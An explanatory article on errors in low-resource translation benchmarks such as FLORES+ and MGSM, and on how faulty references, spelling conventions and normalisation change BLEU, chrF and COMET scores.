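# Errors in low-resource evaluation sets and what they do to automatic scores

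## What are these evaluation sets, and what makes a score valid?

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test items that lets researchers in different laboratories compare translation programs or language models on the same material. English has a great many of these sets, but a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or annotated data regardless of how many people speak it, often has only a few, and many of those are translated from English. When a company or research group announces progress in Zulu, Khmer or Aymara, the evidence is usually a score on one of these sets.

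An automatic score depends on a source sentence or question, the system's output, something to compare the output with, and a scoring rule. In translation, the scoring rule compares the output with a reference, a translation that a person wrote in advance. In a question or classification test, it compares the output with a label, the answer that the set counts as correct. Suppose a researcher gives a system the English sentence "They read the letter" and asks for a Swahili translation. A program scores how closely the system's Swahili resembles the reference, then does the same for a thousand or so other sentences.

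One multilingual model scored 26.95 in this way for English into Swahili and 3.89 for English into Zulu, on the test described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021). The model was probably much better at Swahili, but part of the gap could come from the Zulu reference or from how the scoring rule treats a language with long words. Nobody can separate these causes using the two scores alone.

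### How FLORES was built

FLORES is the main translation test for low-resource languages. Goyal and colleagues at Facebook made the version with 101 languages. The company, by then renamed Meta, extended it to 204 languages as FLORES-200, which Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) document in *No Language Left Behind*. Volunteers and researchers now maintain it as FLORES+.

Every language has the same 3,001 sentences, taken from 842 English web articles. About a third are news from Wikinews, a third children's non-fiction from Wikijunior, and a third travel advice from Wikivoyage. The sentences average 21 words, and short runs of consecutive sentences come from the same article. The set has 997 sentences for tuning a system, 1,012 for testing during development, and 992 that are kept hidden on a server. Because the versions match sentence by sentence, a researcher can test Spanish into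 Aymara as easily as English into Aymara, though the Spanish source is then itself a translation.

For each language, the FLORES-101 team hired one agency to translate and a second to check. Before any reviewer read the work, a program tested it for the wrong language, untranslated English, odd lengths, and text copied from a public translation engine. Copying was the biggest problem, although the guidelines forbade it. The program flagged a sentence as a likely copy if its BLEU score (a measure of overlap, defined below) against one engine's output was above 50 and at least about 20 points higher than against a second engine's. If more than 10% of a language's sentences failed, the translators had to start again.

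Reviewers then marked errors by type (mistranslation, omission, grammar, spelling, unnatural phrasing and several others) and severity, and these counts determined each language's score out of 100. Translations scoring under 90 went back to the translators, which happened for 45 of the 101 languages. The team left out several other candidate languages that never reached 90 after repeated attempts.

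For FLORES-200, the translators and reviewers of each language first agreed on script, spelling and how to handle loanwords. All the translators then translated the same 200 sentences and received comments on them before starting the rest. Of the 73 languages that went through this process, 10 needed re-translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues credit the new workflow for the drop in re-translations. This is plausible, since much of the trouble in a language without a settled standard is disagreement about what counts as correct. Still, the final review covered a 20% sample, about 600 sentences, so most of each translation was accepted on the basis of that sample. Native speakers have since re-read some of the translations and scored them below 90.

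Reviewers normally needed a translation degree and at least five years' experience. For many languages, the agencies could not find such people, so they accepted reviewers with general language degrees, or with long commercial experience and no degree. Mistakes could also carry over from one version to another, because translators adapted four of the Arabic varieties from the Modern Standard Arabic text and converted four other versions from one script to another.

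### When the translation is the question

Other benchmarks are made by translating an existing one. The usual example is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), which *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) introduced. Professional translators translated the first 250 problems from the test set of GSM8K, an English collection of school arithmetic problems, into ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Five people worked on Thai and one on Swahili, and another translator checked a random subset.

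The answers stayed in their original Arabic numerals, so all the versions share one set of labels. To score a model, a program finds a keyword such as "Answer" in the model's reply and extracts the number (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025). The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and each question is worth 0.4 percentage points.

A translator's mistake in FLORES damages the reference translation that systems are scored against, while a mistake in MGSM damages the problem that the system has to solve. If the Swahili text loses a "per week" or turns "twice as many" into "two more", a model can reason correctly about the Swahili and still give a number that the scoring program marks wrong. Researchers have since corrected errors of this kind in MGSM.

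### The scoring rules

Accuracy needs little explanation, but translation is harder to score because one sentence has many good translations. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts the word sequences that an output shares with the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

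Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its word pairs, and so on up to runs of four. c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference. In practice the program adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing.

Suppose the reference is "The nurse gave the child clean water" and a system writes "boy" for "child". Six of its seven words match, as do four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four four-word sequences. This gives a BLEU of 48.9, so changing one word in seven removes about half the score. The factor BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. If the system had stopped after "The nurse gave the", every sequence in its output would occur in the reference, and only the penalty would bring the score down from 100 to 47.2.

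BLEU requires text to be split into words. Burmese and Khmer do not separate words with spaces, so the score depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits a sentence into units. Goyal and colleagues trained one tokenizer on all their languages and called the resulting score spBLEU, which is the score used for the Swahili and Zulu figures above. When compared with BLEU using a tokenizer made for Indian languages, spBLEU ranked results almost identically for Hindi (rank correlation 0.99) but much less similarly for Tamil (0.41).

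chrF compares runs of one to six characters instead of words. It combines P, the share of the output's character runs that the reference contains, with R, the share of the reference's runs that the output contains:

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The usual setting is β = 2, which gives more weight to R and so penalizes omissions more heavily. In Swahili, "they read" is *walisoma* and "I read" is *nilisoma*. BLEU treats these as two unrelated words and gives no credit, while chrF gives 59 because the verb and the tense marker are the same. The credit for the verb is fair, but the score is rather generous given that the subjects differ. Popović's *chrF++* (2017) added whole words to the comparison, which Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* specifies as single words and word pairs.

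*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) replaces counting with a trained model. It starts from a language model already trained on text in many languages, which converts the source, the output and the reference each into a list of numbers. A small network then computes one score from the differences and products of those lists. Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to people's ratings of earlier translations.

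COMET scores need careful interpretation. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 0.837 for a real English–German system and 0.335 for a file of empty lines, so a system can score above 0.3 without translating anything. The paper also reports that one set of Chinese translations scored 0.911 with an old release of the software and 0.862 with a newer one.

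Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. For example, the model that Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) present in *CometKiwi* takes only the source and the output, so it can score a Swahili translation of "They read the letter" even if nobody has written a correct Swahili version. This is attractive for languages in which references are scarce or doubtful. But without a reference the model has no information about which language the user wanted, so Zouhar and colleagues left it out of their test with outputs in the wrong language.

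Researchers often check automatic scores against Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a procedure in which human annotators mark each error in a translation with a type and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a major error 5 penalty points, a minor one 1, a trivial punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25, so a perfect sentence scores 0. Omitting the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error because it changes the meaning.

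Ratings of translations depend a good deal on who judges and how. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate English–German entries from WMT, the annual machine translation competition. One human translation had ranked last of ten in the competition's own ratings but ranked third in the new ones, behind only the two other human translations.

### Three links from data to claim

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The same score of 3.89 for Zulu might be good evidence that a model does worse than another on the test sentences, but poor evidence of how useful the model is to a Zulu speaker. Getting from the test sentences to a broad claim about languages takes three steps, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

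A valid score first requires correct data. The reference has to be a good translation in the set's stated language and variety, and the label has to be the right answer to the question as translated. If they are not, the score is wrong even when the program computes it correctly.

Even with perfect references, a score is useful only to the extent that it agrees with the judgments of competent readers. Goyal and colleagues used spBLEU to rank seven English–Chinese systems that people had already ranked. The two rankings were similar but had different systems in first place, and the top position is what matters to someone choosing a system.

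The third link is between the languages tested and the languages the claim covers. FLORES-200 covers only a small part of the world's roughly seven thousand languages, with 204 entries, some of which are the same language in two scripts. These languages were not chosen at random. Costa-jussà and colleagues excluded languages with very few speakers, and many without a written standard or with a mainly oral tradition. They favoured languages that have a Wikipedia. FLORES-101 also dropped candidate languages that never reached a quality score of 90. The hardest languages to translate were therefore the most likely to be left out, and an average score over the set probably overstates how well systems translate the world's languages.

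Errors along these links do different kinds of damage, depending on whether they are random. On the same test, the multilingual model scored 3.89 and a Zulu model from Masakhane, a research community for African languages, scored 11.85. If the Zulu translator occasionally misspelled a word, both scores fell slightly, and the ranking very likely stands. A longer test would also average out much of the unevenness. But if the translator had pasted in sentences from a public translation engine, that engine would score far too high against its own output, and a longer test made the same way would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. This is why the FLORES teams worried more about copying than about typing mistakes.

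An error can favour a language in the same way. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET after removing the worst-rated quarter of the English–German examples from its training data. Its average score for a set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790, while the Chinese average stayed at 0.770. German now scored higher than Chinese, although the translations in both languages were the same as before.

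Whether such a bias matters depends on the comparison. Faulty Swahili questions in MGSM may lower every model's score by about the same amount and leave the ranking of models in Swahili intact. The same questions still widen the gap between each model's Swahili and English scores.

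## What errors have native speakers found in the translations?

The final FLORES reviews covered about a fifth of each translation, so many mistakes could have remained in the rest. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers review the public sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu. These sentences consist of dev, which is used for tuning, and devtest, the development test on which researchers usually report results. Abdulmumin and colleagues knew of no earlier published review.

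The reviewers were volunteers, including university students and researchers with degrees in computing or linguistics. Their instructions were to compare each translation with the English, look for mistranslations, omissions, additions and grammatical mistakes, and then check whether the translation read clearly. They rewrote faulty sentences following the guidelines of the Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), the community of researchers that maintains FLORES+.

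| Language | dev sentences corrected | devtest sentences corrected | Edit rate, dev | Edit rate, devtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) | 19.2% | 40.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Xitsonga | no figure | 83 (8.2%) | no figure | 20.9% |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The edit rate is the number of words an editor would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the old translation into the corrected one, divided by the length of the corrected one. It covers only the corrected sentences. Outside Hausa, a correction changed about a fifth of the sentence, and more than nine in ten of the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga sentences were not changed.

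### The Hausa numbers

Nearly two thirds of the Hausa dev sentences needed a correction, against about one in fourteen in devtest. With a thousand sentences in each part, chance cannot explain the gap, and the two parts had similar correction rates in Northern Sotho and isiZulu. The Hausa dev translations may have been much worse because the agency gave them to a different translator, or the reviewers of the two parts may have had different standards for what to correct. Abdulmumin and colleagues do not report how many people reviewed Hausa or how they divided the sentences.

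The size of the corrections suggests that the difference between dev and devtest comes from the reviewing. Corrected sentences took about five edits on average in dev and about ten in devtest. This is what one would expect if the devtest reviewers rewrote only the sentences that were badly wrong, while the dev reviewers also repaired small faults such as missing letters. The team found such faults all over the Hausa text, so a reviewer who repaired every one would change most sentences. A weaker translator for dev would explain the number of corrections, but not why the few corrected devtest sentences needed so many edits.

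In *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets* (Öktem, Farhi and colleagues, 2025), two linguists went through the dev and devtest parts of the Standard Moroccan Tamazight text twice. They changed 39% of dev and 34% of devtest.

If the reviewing explains the Hausa gap, the corrected Hausa devtest probably still has small errors in several hundred sentences. Anyone with the files could check this by counting the misspelled letters in the 942 unchanged devtest sentences.

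The share of corrected sentences is a poor measure of translation quality. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that revisers changed about two thirds of the FLORES+ sentences in Norwegian Bokmål, although qualified Norwegian translators are not scarce. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that editors altered an average of 42.8% of the first versions in WMT24++, a newer test set with human translations into 54 languages. Experts working on *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, rated its German machine translations 4.87 out of 5 for accuracy but still changed 12.1% of the words. They rated the Swahili translations lower but changed them less.

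### Did a machine write the Hausa?

Many sentences in the Hausa text were incoherent or unclear, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that a large part of it came from a translation engine. They ran the English sentences through Google Translate and compared the results with the dataset. Few sentences matched exactly, but both contained several of the same wrong word choices. Some of the new Google translations were better than those in the dataset.

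Odd mistakes shared by two translations suggest a common origin more strongly than shared correct words do, because competent translators often choose the same correct word independently. But a person translating word by word makes many of the same mistakes as a weak translation engine. The Hausa text, for example, translated the organization name Planned Parenthood as *Iyayen Tsararru*, literally "planned parents", which a hurried person with a dictionary might also write.

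Abdulmumin and colleagues do not count the shared mistakes, and they had no independent Hausa translation from which to estimate how many mistakes a human translator would share with Google by chance. They note that Google's system may have changed since the translators did their work, which could explain why so few sentences matched.

The copy check in FLORES-101 does not settle the matter either, since a translator could have passed it by editing machine output heavily enough. Some use of an engine is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Burchell, Maillard and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* when they accepted the corrections into FLORES+, citing "evidence that it was built upon Google Translate outputs". Comparing the translations with a saved copy of Google's Hausa output from 2020 or 2021 would be a much better test.

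### Fifty sentences in four languages

In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) graded FLORES+ translations in Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, a language of Kachin State in Myanmar. One native speaker per language, each with some translation experience, marked errors using the FLORES-101 categories and severities. The technical vocabulary made this so slow that the team covered only the first 50 dev sentences.

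| Language | Correct | Minor errors | Major errors | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asante Twi | 27 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| Japanese | 34 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 21 | 15 | 13 | 40 | 71 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 23 | 14 | 1 | 64 | 86 |

The first four columns count sentences. The minor and major counts can be calculated from the published sentence-level score and the other two counts. A critical error makes the sentence unfit for use.

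The FLORES teams required a score of 90, but Goyal and colleagues never fully defined the score. Taguchi and colleagues therefore wrote two formulas of their own:

$$Q_{\text{sentence}} = 100 \cdot \frac{3C + 2E_{\text{minor}} + E_{\text{major}}}{3N}$$

$$Q_{\text{word}} = 100 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{e_{\text{minor}} + 5\,e_{\text{major}} + 10\,e_{\text{critical}}}{W}\right)$$

C is the number of correct sentences, each E is the number of sentences with errors of that severity, and N is the total number of sentences, here 50. In the second formula, each e is a number of errors and W is the number of words in the text.

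Scores by sentence and by word can differ widely. Suppose every third sentence has one major error and the sentences average 21 words. The score by sentence is 78, because a major error removes two thirds of a sentence's marks whatever its length. The score by word is 92, because the five points deducted for the same error are spread over 63 words. This translation would miss the 90 mark by sentence but pass it by word.

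The scores below 90 are on a scale that Taguchi and colleagues built, and it is unknown whether the original reviewers would have failed the same sentences. Whether Asante Twi scores below 90 depends on the formula chosen. Jinghpaw would score below 90 under any sensible weighting, because only one of its 50 sentences was correct and 13 were unfit for use. These results come from one annotator per language, who checked 50 sentences from the start of the file.

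Two of the Japanese figures also look wrong. The corrections changed 13.2% of the characters but apparently only 2.9% of the words, although changing a single character changes the word it belongs to. In Asante Twi, they changed 15.5% of the characters and 26.0% of the words. The Japanese word figure may be a misprint for 29.0%, but that is a guess. The annotator also seems to have marked untranslated text 25 times, although only 16 of the Japanese sentences had any error. The count of 34 correct sentences doesn't depend on either figure, so there are still faulty references in Japanese, even though it has many professional translators.

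### The kinds of error

Mistranslations are the most obviously harmful errors. In Tamazight, a warning that the walls and roofs of ice caves can collapse became a statement that walls and ice caves can be high, followed by something about a "skin fissure" closing. In Northern Sotho, a sentence about a baby called Nadia, born by Caesarean section, made Nadia both the baby and the patient. In Japanese, a politician's complaint that his rival was all style and no substance became a claim that the rival looked better in photographs than in person.

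Omission was almost as common as mistranslation in Jinghpaw, where the annotator marked it in 20 of the 50 sentences. In one, the English describes police at a London protest asking protesters to return to the pavement, explaining that they had to balance the right to protest against the traffic building up. The Jinghpaw leaves out the right to protest and the traffic, and instead reads as an instruction to move sideways and organize the houses that blocked the way. Smaller omissions can matter too. A Northern Sotho translator left out "scientific" where the English was about scientific tools.

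Names cause trouble because a translator has to know what a name refers to before deciding whether to translate it. Another sentence about the London protest describes the crowd moving up Whitehall, the street of government offices, and the isiZulu version translated the street's name as *Odongeni Olumhlophe*, roughly "the white wall". The corrected version keeps the English name and adds the isiZulu prefix for a place, giving *e-Whitehall*. Sometimes either choice is defensible. The South Azerbaijani translator rendered the name of the racing car Black Beauty in native words, while the annotator preferred to spell out the English sounds. Names also affect scores directly, since a program that only copies them from the English gets some BLEU points.

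The Hausa translations often used plain letters such as b, d and k in place of ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, which stand for different sounds. A reader can usually guess the intended word, but the wrong letter can change the meaning, as with *baki* ("mouth") and *baƙi* ("guests"). The Tamazight translations had similar errors in the language's own script, Tifinagh, which has separate letters for emphatic consonants. For example, the word for "three" had a plain r instead of an emphatic one.

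The South Azerbaijani text in FLORES+ was often missing the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that stops a letter from connecting to the next one. The language uses a form of the Arabic script in which the same letter can stand for the vowel ə or the consonant h, and writers put a non-joiner after it to show that it is a vowel. The word for "newspaper", *ruznamə*, needs one before the ending that means "his" or "her". Where the non-joiner was missing, the text had either an ordinary space, which breaks one word into two, or nothing, which makes the vowel look like an h. The annotator marked spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences, but spelling varies in modern South Azerbaijani, and another reader might have accepted some of these.

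Some terms do not exist in the target language. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted word for a "net point" in tennis, a "goal" in football or a "pit stop" in motor racing. There was none for "spring" either, because Kachin State does not have four seasons. Bad translations of such sentences are due more to the choice of English texts than to the translator, and a new translator would have the same problem.

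Loanwords that have a native alternative are harder to judge. The Northern Sotho text used *pabamente* for "pavement" although the language has *tsela ya maoto*. Öktem and colleagues replaced many Arabic and French loanwords in the Tamazight text with terms from the dictionaries of Morocco's Royal Institute of Amazigh Culture, or from other Tamazight varieties when Moroccan ones had no word. These replacements follow the official standard, but ordinary speakers may know some of the loanwords better. Even the dictionaries list several forms of "to give" without showing which one is standard. Some of the 36% of Tamazight sentences that changed therefore reflect vocabulary policy and should be counted separately from mistranslations such as the ice cave.

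### The wrong variety

A fluent, accurate translation can still be in the wrong language. In the FLORES GitHub repository, users reported that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Najdi and Moroccan Arabic texts were nearly identical to Modern Standard Arabic. Others found Mandarin in traditional characters under the code for Cantonese.

Both mistakes may come from habit, since speakers of these languages usually write formal text, such as news articles, in the standard language. The translators of four Arabic varieties also worked from the Standard Arabic text. When a Moroccan Arabic reference is written in Standard Arabic, a system that produces real Moroccan Arabic will score worse than one that wrongly produces Standard Arabic.

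Sometimes only the label is wrong. Meta released the Tamazight text as Central Atlas Tamazight, a regional variety, and relabeled it as Standard Moroccan Tamazight after speakers complained. Users also pointed out that the Lombard and Sardinian labels did not specify which variety or spelling system the translators had used.

A correct language label can also be too broad. The code for Tsonga covers both South African Xitsonga, which is in FLORES+, and Mozambican Xichangana, which was not. For *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026) worked with native speakers to produce a Xichangana version. The spelling *sv* occurs 3,681 times in that version and five times in the South African text, which has *sw* instead. The same Google translations scored about 15 spBLEU points lower on devtest against the Xichangana references than against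 the Xitsonga ones.

That gap may not come entirely from the difference in language variety. The Xichangana translators worked from Portuguese, and their sentences were on average a fifth shorter than the South African versions, with 40 less than half as long. Some may therefore have lost content in translation. The spelling differences, though, are too regular to be accidental.

### Corrections and newer test sets

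In 2024, OLDI accepted the four African corrections and a corrected Asturian text, and in 2025 it accepted revised Tamazight and Norwegian texts. Dale and colleagues list no 2025 contribution that corrects Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw or South Azerbaijani. OLDI does not control the 992 hidden sentences, so corrections to FLORES+ do not change them. The public text now changes between releases, so two Hausa scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same version.

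The maintainers have tightened the rules for new translations. Burchell and colleagues required separate codes for the language, script and variety, and rejected codes for groups of languages where a narrower code exists. They also barred translators from using or even consulting machine translation. They made an exception for texts in Aragonese, Aranese, Asturian and Valencian that people had made by editing machine output, because a major competition already used them, and noted this in the files' descriptions. The call for contributions from WMT (2026) keeps the ban but lets translators ask for an exception in advance. Like the ban in the FLORES-101 guidelines, this ban depends largely on the translators' honesty.

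Newer datasets address some of these problems by design. SMOL, which Dale and colleagues describe, avoids specialized vocabulary. Its first part has 863 English sentences that cover about 5,500 of the most common English words, and its second part has 584 short documents written by a language model. People have translated SMOL into 123 languages. But SMOL is training data, so a system trained on it may still have to translate specialized terms such as "net point" when tested on FLORES+.

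According to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the BOUQuET test set was built with more attention to linguistic diversity than FLORES+ or WMT24++. Volunteers can add translations in more languages. The test set includes machine translations with human ratings, so researchers can check an automatic metric against people's judgments before trusting it.

*Alexandria* (2026) is a set of translated conversations in Arabic dialects. A second person from the translator's country checked every conversation, including whether the dialect was authentic. These reviewers left 68.4% of the turns unchanged, made minor edits to 30.6% and found major problems in 1%.

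WMT24++ has 998 English texts of about a paragraph each, from fiction, news, social media and transcribed speech. It includes both the first translation and the edited version, so anyone can see what the editors changed. Another team added six varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. After two linguists reviewed the work, the team used chrF++ to compare the varieties with one another and confirmed that the texts were distinct. Running the same comparison before the release of FLORES-200 would have picked out the four Arabic texts.

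## How does a faulty reference change a BLEU or chrF score?

Suppose a system correctly translates "Yesterday evening the guests arrived at the emir's house" into Hausa as *Jiya da yamma baƙi sun isa gidan sarki*. The reference is identical except that its translator typed *baki* ("mouth") instead of *baƙi* ("guests"). BLEU counts matching runs of words, and chrF counts matching runs of characters. The table shows how many of the output's runs of each kind still occur in the reference.

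| Length of run | Word runs that match | Character runs that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 30 of 31 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 28 of 30 |
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 26 of 29 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 24 of 28 |
| 5 | not counted | 22 of 27 |
| 6 | not counted | 20 of 26 |

The two texts are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{1/4} = 50$$

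A perfect translation gets a BLEU score of 50 because one letter in the reference is wrong. chrF averages the six fractions in the last column and gives 87.3. The missing hook spoils 10 of the 26 word runs (38%) but only 21 of the 171 character runs (12%). BLEU also multiplies its fractions together, so the lowest one, 1 of 5, pulls the whole score down.

If the reference had *yara* ("children") in place of *baƙi*, a real mistranslation, BLEU would still be 50 while chrF would fall to 77.3. BLEU would be 84.1 if the faulty word were at the start of the sentence, because fewer runs of words would contain it.

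### Random faults

Suppose that, across a whole test set, each reference word has a chance *f* of a misspelling that no system reproduces. A matching run of *n* words then survives with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and averaging the exponents 1 to 4 gives

$$\text{BLEU}_{\text{faulty}} \approx \text{BLEU}_{\text{correct}} \cdot (1-f)^{2.5}$$

If 2% of the words in the reference are misspelled, every system loses about 5% of its score. If 10% are misspelled, every system loses 23%, so two systems that would score 30 and 26 against a correct reference get 23.1 and 20.0. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.1 and is easier to mistake for chance.

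The corrections that Abdulmumin and colleagues made to FLORES give some idea of how much a faulty reference can lower a score. On the sentences that reviewers corrected, BLEU between the old and corrected translations ranged from 56.6 (Hausa devtest) to 76.3 (isiZulu dev). These figures compare two versions of the reference, and the paper reports no system scored against both, so they do not measure the change in any system's score. They are closer to a worst case, because a system that wrote exactly the corrected text would get roughly these scores on those sentences against the old references.

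If an ordinary system loses the same proportion of its score on the corrected sentences and nothing on the others, a BLEU of 20 against the corrected reference would fall by about 0.3 points on the Northern Sotho devtest, 1.3 on the isiZulu devtest and 3.6 on the Hausa dev set. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because BLEU is not an average over sentences. They suggest that the old Northern Sotho reference lowered scores slightly, while the old Hausa dev reference could hide a real difference between systems.

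### Faults that one system shares

The estimate fails when a system makes the same mistakes as the reference. For example, two Hausa systems might be equally good except that one writes the hooked letters and the other leaves them plain. If one word in ten has such a letter and the reference is correct, the formula above gives 30 for the system that writes the hooks and 23.1 for the other. If the reference also lacks the hooks, the two scores swap and the worse system ranks higher.

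References made from machine output are the most serious case. If a translator took a 21-word sentence from an engine and changed four well-spaced words, the result would have a BLEU of about 38 against the engine's output, below the 50 at which Goyal and colleagues began to suspect copying. (FLORES-101 counted word pieces, so its figure would differ somewhat.) The engine would then score about 38 on that sentence against its own edited output, more than the 26.95 the multilingual model scored for Swahili.

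*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the advantage can be, using an experiment at Amazon. The team had a large collection of Hindi translations that people had made by correcting an older system's output. The corrected translations were closer to the older system's output than to a newer model's in 55.3% of segments, and closer to the newer model's in 23.7%. The team then used translations of this kind as references for 5,000 test segments.

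Training the newer model to imitate the corrected translations raised its BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, but the share of its segments that passed seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. A version trained to learn from the corrections without copying them improved that share by 14.9 points, yet its BLEU was 36.4, the lowest of all the versions tested. A language model did the checking, but professional translators who judged 2,000 of the segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points.

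Part of this gap is a matter of taste, because the company's style guide asked for everyday words borrowed from English, such as the Hindi spelling of "enter", while the corrected translations used the formal *darj*. The best version also became less accurate, so it may have deserved some of its low BLEU. Nor did better quality always mean lower BLEU, since the version with the second-largest quality gain also had the second-highest BLEU. Still, 8 points of BLEU can come almost entirely from resembling the reference's origin.

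Human translators can cause a milder form of the same problem. Translationese, wording that follows the source sentence closely, shares many common word sequences with machine output. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites evidence that references in translationese raise BLEU through matches on common, unspecific phrases, and that references made by correcting machine output seem to inflate BLEU but not COMET. The Amazon figures fit the COMET finding, since imitating the corrected translations raised COMET by less than 0.1 points on a scale of 100.

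Changing the reference can also change which methods look worthwhile. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared an ordinary English–German reference with one that people had paraphrased as freely as they could. Scores against the ordinary reference undervalued systems that produce more natural German. The paper therefore raises the possibility that researchers have discarded methods that improved translation.

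### Spelling conventions

The clearest measurement of how spelling alone affects a score comes from Yorùbá. The language marks tone with accents and distinguishes some letters with a dot underneath, so *èdè* is "language" and *edé* is "crayfish". Much online text omits these marks. For *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation*, Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) built a program to restore them and tested it on Yorùbá sentences in which they had randomly removed or replaced many of the marks. The damaged text had the same words in the same order as the original, but its BLEU against the original was 19.0.

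The team then translated 6,633 English sentences with several systems. Google's system lost many of the marks and scored a BLEU of 3.7 and a chrF of 18.5. After the program restored the marks, the same translations scored 10.6 and 34.4. The best system the team trained itself had a BLEU of 12.4, so spelling accounted for roughly four fifths of its BLEU lead over Google's.

Four native speakers rated 100 sentences from each of three systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Google averaged 3.69 for how well the meaning came across, about the same as the better of the team's two systems (3.58). For fluency, it averaged 3.74, while both of the team's systems averaged about 4.5. Google's low BLEU score reflected a real problem with its Yorùbá, but it made a readable translation look nearly worthless. In this experiment, the references had the marks and Google's output did not. If the references had lacked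 them, a system that wrote correct Yorùbá would have lost points instead.

Swiss German has no standard spelling, so neither the system nor the reference needs to be at fault. For *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023) collected machine translations that native speakers had rated as perfect and that differed in spelling. They then changed the meaning of one in each pair. One set of three reads:

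- *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde* ("Six members of staff have been treated for injuries")
- *Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde* (the same meaning in another spelling)
- *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde* ("Six members of staff were punished because of injuries")

With the first sentence as the reference, the respelled one has a BLEU of about 26, using the usual smoothing for n-gram lengths that have no match, and the one about punishment has a BLEU of 64. Their chrF scores are nearly equal, at 80.9 and 80.6 respectively, so chrF penalizes the change of meaning about as little as the change of spelling. Across a whole test set, a system whose training text happened to use the reference translator's spelling would score higher than an equally good system that had learned a different spelling.

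### Normalising text before scoring

A scoring program can avoid some of these losses by first converting the output and the reference to a common form. The safest conversion changes only the character codes, which readers never see. Gorman and Pinter (2025) point out in *Døñ't Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs* that a computer can store é either as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares them treats them as different. Unicode, the standard that assigns these codes, includes procedures for converting them to one form. A reference in the wrong form would lower every score, and no native speaker could see the fault.

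Merging letters that sound alike is riskier. Amharic has several letters for the same sound, so a writer can spell "eye" as ዓይን or አይን. In *A Case Against Implicit Standards*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2025) mapped such letters to one form in both output and reference at scoring time, which raised three models' BLEU scores by 0.24 to 1.03 points. They had picked test sentences with at least nine of these letters, so the gain on ordinary text would probably be smaller. In Ge'ez, the classical language that uses the same script, the same step would merge different words, such as ሰረገ ("to hold a wedding") and ሠረገ ("to get inside").

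Replacing special characters with plain letters before scoring also calls for caution in Hausa and Yorùbá. Turning every ƙ into k would compensate for missing hooks in the reference, but it would also accept *baki* ("mouth") for *baƙi* ("guests"). A researcher who suspects errors in the reference can publish scores with and without the replacement, and the difference shows how much of the result depends on spelling.

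Any such step has to be the same for all the systems being compared. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences as high as 1.8 points between common settings, mainly because researchers split and normalised the reference in different ways. A one-point gain over another paper's published score may therefore be only a difference in preparation. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that handles the reference itself, so users don't prepare it.

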